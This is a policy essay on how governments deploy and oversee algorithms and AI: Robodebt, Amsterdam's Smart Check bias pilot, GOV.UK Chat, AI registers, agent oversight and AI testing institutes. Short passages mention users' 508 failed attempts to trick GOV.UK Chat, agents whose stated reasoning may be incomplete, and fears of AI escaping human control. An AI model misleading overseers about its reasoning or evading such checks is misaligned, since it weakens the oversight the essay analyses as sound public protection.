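Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used simple arithmetic rather than AI. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings, averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. They therefore seemed to have hidden income while on benefits. The agency sent a debt notice and left the person to find old payslips and prove it wrong.

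In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might be unlawful. The agency tried its online system on a small group in mid-2016 and extended it nationwide that September. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, almost five years after the lawyers' warning. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

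Robodebt had a limited release, but this did not protect anyone. The government had included well over A$1 billion of expected savings in its budget, so a large number of debts looked like success and stopping the scheme would be expensive.

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks claims later. When it suspected fraud, it often stopped the payments and demanded a whole year's benefit back, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a risk model that took into account whether an applicant was Dutch.

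In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, gave the best-known internal warning in a memo saying that it had treated one large group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside. The all-or-nothing demands ended in October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court changed its reading of the law. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims.

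In both countries, a government lawyer identified the problem years before the scheme ended. Neither lawyer had the authority to stop the scheme, and there was no agreed error rate above which a manager had to stop it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In the years after the childcare affair broke, Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, is unusually detailed because the city shared its code and documents. The city also ran the reporters' tests on its own data and gave them the totals, though it could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly.

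Smart Check scored each application on 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and housing. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. It also wanted to treat groups equally, but there are several ways to measure equal treatment.

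| Result of the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model showed bias against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

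No model that makes mistakes can satisfy all of these measures when the groups differ in how many cases need investigation. For any group:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

Here *p* is the share of applications that need investigation. FPR is the share of sound applications that the model flags, TPR is the share of problem applications that it flags, and FDR is the share of flags that are wrong. If two groups have the same FDR and TPR but *p* is higher in one, that group's FPR must also be higher. The table implies that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. That gap may itself be unfair, because the data came from past investigations, which reflected whom caseworkers had chosen to suspect.

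The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationality. The old manual process was also biased, but against women.

Engineers then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave problem cases less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the nationality was Western, and did the reverse for sound applications. This almost removed the gap between the two groups, but it widened the gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants.

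In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, but investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than before. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off score was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas the manual process flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A higher cut-off would have reduced investigations, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, since the pilot lasted only about three months.

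The pilot had one serious design flaw. The model replaced the manual process entirely, so the city could not compare the two over the same months. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to each, it would have known whether caseworkers were also treating women differently that summer.

Amsterdam announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving Smart Check, less than six months after the pilot began, according to Lighthouse Reports' dates. Lighthouse Reports attributes the decision to the pilot's results. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes those results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the decision to the city council, which shared the concerns of a council representing people on benefits. If the city had published a stopping condition beforehand, the results would have determined whether the project continued. Instead, stopping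 it depended on politicians being willing to abandon a project after years of work, and it would be unwise to count on that elsewhere.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the tool's entry in the public register of algorithms, it uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages on the government's website and instructs a language model to base its answer on them rather than on what it learned in training. The tool makes no decisions about anyone, so it carries much less risk than Smart Check, but the Government Digital Service still took about two years to release it in steps.

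| Release | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot, on the web | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| Second pilot, in the GOV.UK app | 641 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Unannounced release to all app users, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | More than 15,000 by mid-May |
| Official launch in the app, 14 May 2026 | Open to all app users who opt in | – |

The pilot figures come from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and the figures for the quiet release come from its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). At launch the app had 563,000 registered users, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

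Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools scored an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, so many of the inaccurate answers were merely incomplete. The tool answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If both rates held after the quiet release and every question was in scope, about 1,300 of the first 15,000 questions got an answer that didn't meet the standards (15,000 × 0.88 × 0.10).

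Testing also led the team to add clarifying questions to the tool, because people in the web pilot sometimes phrased their questions too vaguely to get an answer. Users tried 508 times to trick the tool into giving an inappropriate answer, and the safeguards stopped every attempt. Users also wanted answers faster than the average of 10.7 seconds. The team could show each answer as the model generates it, but would have to redesign some of the safeguards first.

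Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Government Digital Service was pleased that 73% of app users found the tool useful, but that figure appears to come from 45 survey responses. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

A small outside test suggests that the tool is less accurate on tax questions than its 90% average. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British charity initiative, asked it common tax questions in May and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The tool handled a question about bank interest well, but it said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. The tax can apply as though the person had sold the house at its market value. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, and the tool could average 90% and still be wrong a quarter of the time on one topic. The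 Government Digital Service should therefore publish accuracy by topic.

In August the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental. New users see three screens that explain what the tool does, warn that AI makes mistakes and ask for consent to use their data. These are sensible precautions, and people can read the website instead. However, none of the agency's posts on the pilots and launch gives an accuracy level below which the agency would withdraw the tool.

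### Finding flaws in government software

The British programme that uses frontier AI to look for security flaws also began with pilots. It found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories of source code across 18 departments. Such a trial poses little direct risk to the public, so Narayan had good reason to extend it quickly.

The total is still a poor measure of success because Narayan gave no breakdown by severity, and a single flaw that exposes tax records matters more than a hundred that expose nothing. A department deciding whether to expand the work would also want to know how many warnings were false, how long repairs took, and whether any repair broke a service. Australia's review of its outdated computers after the Medicare breach suggests that old systems may be the hardest to fix. Narayan said that work on the highest-risk systems would continue.

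### Impact assessments and registers

Most public tools never get the attention that Smart Check did, so governments rely on routine checks. Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The resulting score places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision.

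A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards can take 15% off its risk score. A system that scores 54% would then drop to about 46%, which moves it from level three to level two and removes the need for a human decision. Good safeguards may justify the lower level, but the department fills in the questionnaire about its own project and has an interest in scoring just below a boundary. Canada reduces this problem by requiring departments to publish the results and to have experts review the riskier systems.

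An algorithm register is a public list of the automated tools that government bodies use, with facts about each. Britain has required its departments to publish records since February 2024, but official counts of those records differ. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025), a report by British MPs, put the number at 33 in January 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* gives over 70 by May. In November, the responsible minister told Parliament there were "over 36" in a written answer titled *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), which was probably an old figure. *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125, and was written after departments had finished publishing records for the tools they had identified by March 2025.

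The share of AI tools in use that have a published record is unknown. Murray (2026), in the answer *Government Departments*, conceded that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. Publication is enforced mainly through budget requests, since a team must promise to publish a record before it asks for money. That works for new projects but may miss tools that a department already owns or that arrive in updates to existing software.

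The Dutch register had a similar gap. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in October 2024 that central government bodies had registered only 5% of the 433 AI systems they reported, and had left more than half without a risk assessment. Even a complete register can mislead. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check, correctly marks the model as out of use, but still says that it is better than staff at assessing applications and treats most groups more equally, and omits the pilot's results. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it gave the model up. Another council considering a similar model would get the wrong impression of Smart Check.

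In the United States, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices in Vought's memo to high-impact uses of AI or stop those uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 AI uses in the 2025 inventories. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required risk information. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that, before the deadline, the FBI had not yet finished an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

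The US Department of Agriculture put 73 of its 82 AI uses into operation without the security authorisation its own rules require, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The auditors picked eight uses that might be high-impact and found that officials had not carried out or documented the required reviews. The department's inventory of AI uses depended on staff reporting their own tools once a year. The department missed the April deadline and promised a rule on impact assessments by the end of September.

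The American inventories offer the clearest known examples of a register leading to corrections. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and filled in the required information for the 90 it kept. The agencies had a list of risky tools, a deadline, and an order to stop using any tool that did not comply, so publication alone probably did not bring about these changes.

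An agency could also escape the rules by deciding that a tool was not high-impact. The Energy Department reclassified two uses, including Microsoft's office assistant, which seems reasonable. Brookings found 32 downgrades between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, including tools that help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of these cases, agencies said the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. That test is weak, because a tool that selects which threats an investigator sees first can determine the outcome even if it does not make the decision.

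### What AI agents change

These checks mostly happen either once before launch or once a year. That suits a system that stays the same, such as a formula for calculating pensions, which will give the same answer in December as it did when lawyers approved it in January.

AI agents can change often, even after they have been approved. A housing office might approve an agent that reads emails and drafts replies, but then the supplier replaces the model and the IT team connects the agent to the payment system. If the supplier updates the model every two months and the office reviews the agent once a year, five of the year's six versions run without approval. Vought's memo partly addresses this by requiring schedules for reassessing a tool, including after significant modifications. But even an unchanged agent may take a series of steps that nobody has seen before.

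In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies to assess how well public bodies are prepared to oversee agentic AI. In these agencies, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility approve a project when a change triggers a review, such as a new kind of data or a move from prototype to use. After approval, governance generally stops. Project teams often see the units as adversaries, and some narrow their plans before asking for permission.

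Schmitz and colleagues conclude that AI agents need continuous oversight because they produce far too many events for one unit to refer each to another. The staff whose work an agent does would monitor it day to day, while a central team would test and audit it and coordinate departments. Officials who had worked in mixed teams reported smoother projects.

Six interviews are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, particularly as the participants came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. But the practical argument does not depend on the interviews. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all would take 33 hours. If only 60 of the actions are hard to undo, such as making a payment, a person can approve those in an hour. Software can record the rest, check a sample, and pause the agent if it does something outside its permissions.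 The record should include the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons, since its visible reasoning may be incomplete.

The weak point in overseeing an agent is the staff. Officials told Schmitz and colleagues that their coworkers often lack digital skills and have heavy workloads, and that many see overseeing an imperfect tool as one more burden. Like the doctors in Utah's prescription pilot, caseworkers who approve 60 payments a day may stop checking them. Administrations therefore have to subtract the time spent on oversight from the time the agent saves. An agent that saves a team 30 hours a week but needs 25 hours of careful supervision may not be worth having.

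The Government Digital Service is already experimenting with agents that would complete tasks for people as well as answer their questions. Users who get a wrong answer still have time to check the source, but they may miss a deadline if an agent submits the wrong form, so 90% accuracy would be much too low for such agents.

### Experimenting on people who cannot opt out

Critics of agile delivery can fairly object that it tests unfinished tools on people who have not agreed to take part and who are often poor. Welfare applicants cannot switch to another office the way a customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can switch banks. The Amsterdam pilot covered every new welfare application that summer.

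American rules strengthen this objection. Vought exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is small and short and the agency's chief AI officer approves it. The agency must let people opt in and out only "when possible" and apply the usual protections, including appeals, only "where practicable". Brookings found that nearly 60% of the federal AI uses whose stage is known were in a pilot or had not yet started. An agency that prolongs a pilot may avoid the rules while the tool is least reliable.

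Releasing a tool to everyone at once would be worse than starting with a small share of cases. Suppose an office handles 100,000 claims a year and its tool wrongly delays 5% of the claims it processes, a fault that takes three months to notice. A full release would delay 1,250 people's claims, compared with 25 if the tool handled only 2% of claims at first. Robodebt was also an experiment on people who could not refuse, and most of them did not know they were part of one.

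Recruiting volunteers is also only a partial solution. People who download a government app and agree to try a chatbot are probably more comfortable with technology than the average claimant. A tool that works well for them may fail for someone who has no smartphone or reads little English, and the pilot would not reveal the failure.

A public body can often begin testing a model without putting anyone at risk, as Amsterdam did when it ran its model on real applications but kept the results from affecting the outcomes. Such a trial can't show how caseworkers will behave once they rely on the tool, so a live pilot may still be necessary. During a live pilot, the public body should tell people that they are part of a trial, give a human decision to anyone who asks for one, and compensate people for anything they lose through a mistake.

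An administration can also arrange for the state to bear the cost of an error. For example, a tool might be allowed to approve claims but not to delay or refuse them, so that its mistakes cost the treasury money without harming claimants. This is harder with debts, because recovering money always affects someone. Even so, Australia could have required an official to obtain fortnightly pay records before anyone had to repay. The agency would then have done the checking it left to claimants, and would probably have discovered within months how many of the debts were false.

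## Staff, money and authority

A benefits office that wants people to approve an AI agent's payments has to find staff to do it, and a government that wants to test frontier AI has to compete with AI companies for engineers. What the staff and engineers find is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on it.

### What the testing bodies can spend

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees in total, but it may have counted only the technical staff. The article puts the government's funding at £360 million (about $480 million).

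The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies about $80 million a year for Britain. The British figure of £360 million therefore probably covers several years, and would last about six at that rate.

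Even the eightfold gap may be overstated. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026), an article on a grant-finding website, reports another $45 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency. Some of that money pays for work on evaluating models. Neither sum includes whatever the National Security Agency spends on its classified tests. Still, the centre has very little money compared with the companies it tests. By Todd's count of July revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $10 million in less than an hour.

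The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Far fewer would have been available to evaluate a model, because the total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes AI research and innovation.

### Pay, hiring and turnover

The British institute pays far more than the civil service normally does. According to its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed in August 2026, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance". The government also pays about £21,600 into the employee's pension. The post is outside the pay framework for government digital staff.

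Companies can still pay much more. The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, and even $2 million is about ten times the institute's pay ceiling. These accounts cover only people who took the government job, so they don't show how many others turned it down or what a typical specialist would earn elsewhere.

Candidates for the advertised post submit a written application, then have a screening interview, a take-home exercise, a technical interview, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders. They then need security clearance, for which they should normally have lived in Britain for five years. Each step has a purpose, but a good candidate may accept another job before the process ends.

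The effect of slow hiring on staffing depends on how long people stay. Suppose specialists leave after two years on average and each replacement takes six months to arrive. Each post is empty for six months out of every 30, so a fifth of posts are vacant at any time. If replacements took three months, a ninth would be vacant. In an institute with 100 posts, the faster hiring would mean about nine more staff at any time. These figures are invented, but short stays are plausible, since some staff call their job a government "tour of duty".

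The American centre has had trouble keeping even a director. The administration first chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026), and the Associated Press reports that the director hired in April lost the job within days. Chris Fall took over later that month and resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Since then, the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also been its acting director.

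Job cuts had threatened the centre's expertise earlier. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports from Axios and Bloomberg that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, or 15%. This was a reported plan, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people eventually left. Lawfare, a legal website, argued that losing staff would also make NIST's other work harder, including its part in a semiconductor programme worth more than $50 billion. Congress later rejected deep cuts to the agency's budget, but even with funding, NIST would need time to replace any staff it lost who knew how to test AI models.

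### Buying from the companies under scrutiny

Governments buy AI systems from some of the same companies whose models they test. *Governing with AI*, by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, describes officials who lack documentation or audit trails for tools that affect people's rights and have to accept the supplier's own assessment. Sometimes a confidentiality clause also prevents outside scrutiny. Professional testers have a similar problem, since the British institute's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained.

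Purchasing also gives a government some leverage. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that technology companies were proposing safety measures in order to keep their federal contracts. Without passing a law, a government could require suppliers to report incidents promptly as a condition of sale. It has to set this condition before it signs the contract, because a ministry that has already moved all its casework into one product can't easily threaten to leave.

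A small country has little bargaining power with AI suppliers on its own. Régis and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI jointly, as some did with vaccines, to obtain audit rights, information about training data and the ability to move their own data to another supplier. If enough buyers insist on a clause, it can become a standard term. Joint buying could also leave every member with the same product and the same faults. A purchasing alliance could avoid this by negotiating common terms with several suppliers and letting each member choose among them.

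Governments can also build their own expertise. Régis and colleagues propose a support team of engineers, lawyers and service designers that would help agencies choose tools, run pilots and intervene when a system needs to be withdrawn. They don't want governments to build everything themselves, which could be slow and create new weak points. In 2025, for example, a fire at a South Korean government data centre disabled 647 systems, some for weeks.

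Recruiting from AI companies brings in skills quickly but creates conflicts of interest. The British institute takes people on secondment, and its senior staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. As of May 2026, it might soon be worth $900 billion. Selling clearly cost him a lot of money, even though later share issues would have reduced his gain.

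A rule about shareholdings does not cover a tester who hopes to work for one of the tested companies next year. A long ban on taking such jobs would discourage people who plan to spend only two years in government from joining. A narrower rule could keep staff off tests of any company they have recently left or are discussing a job with.

### The British reorganisation of July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and within days abolished the three-year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The table combines the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) with details from *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026).

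| Work | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI in public services, the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service, AI incubator, online safety, telecoms | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science, emerging technologies, wider AI adoption | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet but is not a full member. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* says that Narayan leads the new AI Taskforce, which reports to him and to the head of the civil service. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. This arrangement gives the taskforce excellent access, but it is unclear who would decide if Narayan and Vallance disagreed during an emergency.

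The reform centralised strategy and testing but dispersed much of the other work. Ball considers AI policy the most fragmented area after the changes and doubts that Narayan will oversee all of it. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that those working on technology policy would need to speak to three times as many people as before.

Reorganising also took time. Another consultant had given up on getting any work done before September or October. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that by 6 August ministers had still not confirmed which teams would go where. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and technology, worried that other departments might lack the capacity for the work they were taking on, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee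 chair warns* (2026). The disruption came at a bad moment, because OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach in the same week as the reorganisation.

### Central and distributed authority

A central unit can get a warning to the prime minister quickly. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. Burnham also told a parliamentary committee that day that AI could advance beyond human control, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

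The sequence is only weak evidence that the reorganisation made a difference. The institute may have timed its letter for the hearing, and it already had direct access to Downing Street through Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and AI adviser to the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser in September.

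The centre's ability to overrule reluctant departments may matter more than its access to the prime minister. Ball attributes some of the early success of the Government Digital Service, created in 2011, to the Cabinet Office's power to push departments to cooperate. A later reorganisation moved the service to the culture department, which has traditionally had little political weight. Its engineers are just as skilled there, but a large ministry may find them easier to ignore.

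The main alternative to a central AI unit is to leave AI to each sector's regulator. The medicines regulator already understands how a wrong dose harms a patient, and the financial regulator understands lending, whereas a central unit would have to learn both. But a fault in one model might affect a hospital tool, a bank's chatbot and a council service, and no regulator would see all the effects. A product can also fall outside every regulator's powers, as the standalone Grok app did.

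Staffing every regulator separately would also be difficult. If ten regulators each needed five AI specialists, they would have to recruit 50 people, about half the number of technical staff at the AI Security Institute. A shared testing body that advises regulators, while they keep their legal powers, uses scarce specialists better. Britain has something close to this, because the July reform moved the institute but left enforcement with the regulators.

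Central bodies can also leave out the people who know a sector best. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, notes that the announcement did not mention the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which works with the owners of that infrastructure. The White House would need those contacts if a power grid were attacked.

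### Promoting AI and guarding against it

The British taskforce's stated job is to transform public services and unlock growth, and the institute that looks for dangers in AI is now in the same office. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that the taskforce had already announced for use in hospitals, the official who had to disclose the flaw might work for the people who promised the rollout.

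One argument for combining the two jobs is that officials who use AI every day may notice faults sooner. The institute may also have more influence over what government buys, whereas a separate safety body's reports could go unread.

The government cites Britain's Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce as a model for the AI Taskforce. That precedent is a good argument for separating promotion from safety checks, because the Vaccines Taskforce obtained the vaccines while an independent regulator decided whether they were safe enough to use. Britain could protect the institute similarly by giving it the right to publish its findings and report to Parliament without the taskforce's approval. Downing Street's decision to publish the November letter is encouraging, but a future prime minister could keep such a letter private.

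The American centre shows what can happen without that protection. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. By November, the centre had stopped publishing them. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

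### Local authorities and lower-income countries

A city council may use the same AI system as a national ministry but have nobody who can test it. If 300 councils each spent 20 working days assessing the same product, they would spend 6,000 days in total. If one shared team spent 200 days on a much better assessment, and each council spent two days checking the product against its own cases, the total would be 800 days. These numbers are invented, but sharing the work would save time even if they were considerably wrong. The local check is necessary because a tool that works in a city may fail in a rural district with different records.

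Lower-income countries have the same problem at a national level. Régis and colleagues find that smaller nations suffer most from suppliers' bargaining power, because they have limited regulatory capacity and little presence in the bodies that write international standards. People harmed by a government's AI system may also have nowhere to complain, as only 35 countries have a framework for redress. In South Africa, two-thirds of people know little or nothing about AI, and many victims would therefore not recognise that it had played a part.

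Aneja, Gupta and John, in *Exploring the Potential of AI to Usher in a New Governance Paradigm*, a chapter for the United Nations Development Programme, suggest that AI could provide some of the capacity that governments in Asia and the Pacific lack. Forecasting models could help local governments without planners, and searchable archives could preserve knowledge that departments lose when staff leave. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin, because most well-documented cases come from Singapore, South Korea and rich Chinese provinces. They also want officials to apply their own judgement to a model's forecasts, which is difficult in an office that bought the model because it lacked experts.

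Existing complaint systems may be a more practical place to start. Bangkok's reporting platform received almost 600,000 complaints within two years, mostly about roads. A city could add a category for wrong automated decisions at little cost. In Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, software assigns each complaint to an agency with a deadline, and alerts senior officials if several people report the same problem. A rule like that might have moved OpenAI's warning through the Australian government faster. Complaint systems would work only for harms that people notice, though, and tracking officials this closely may tempt them to close cases without solving them.

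Poorer countries also depend on tests that richer ones publish. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, so any government could read them. Countries with no testers of their own lose the most when the American centre stops publishing.

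### Whether skill is what is missing

Some critics think governments need more expertise. In October 2026, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* called for rebuilding that expertise immediately. Another explanation is that governments already know enough but lack the legal authority or political will to act. The British institute is good evidence for this view, since it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested but cannot stop a release. Hiring more testers at the American centre would not bring back publications that officials had ordered it to stop.

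The order that took two Anthropic models offline is harder to interpret. The government was plainly willing to act and had a legal power it was prepared to use. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, sees a need for options between those two extremes, and their absence would be a gap in authority. But if Anthropic's account of the evidence was right, better technical advice might have prevented the order. It would help to know whether the commerce secretary first consulted the department's own testers, and what they said.

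Records of slow responses could help distinguish between the explanations if they showed when officials understood a danger, when they recommended action and what prevented that action.

| What was missing | What the records would show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Officials had the facts and the power but took too long to work out what to do | Europe's late standards for high-risk AI |
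| Legal authority | Officials wanted to act but the law did not let them | Ofcom and the separate Grok app |
| Political will | Officials knew of the problem and leaders could have stopped it but did not | Robodebt after the lawyers' warning |

Some delays don't fit any of these rows. Once Australian staff had confirmed the Medicare weakness, they probably needed only a clear instruction about whom to call. Passing the news on didn't require a new law or more expertise.

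The next year will be a useful test of the EU's AI Office, whose enforcement powers are still new. If it opens investigations but takes many months to finish them, a shortage of specialists is a likely cause. If its staff recommend investigations that the Commission declines to open, the problem is political. Britain's institute lacks legal power, and the government could show how much this matters by publishing how often companies fix the flaws the institute finds before they release a model. If they usually do, the lack of power matters less than it seems.

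A government's expertise also depends on political will, because legislators decide how many specialists it can afford. Congress could multiply the American centre's budget in a single vote, but recruiting and vetting the new staff would take months. If lawmakers fund these posts only once an emergency has begun, the specialists will probably arrive after it is over.
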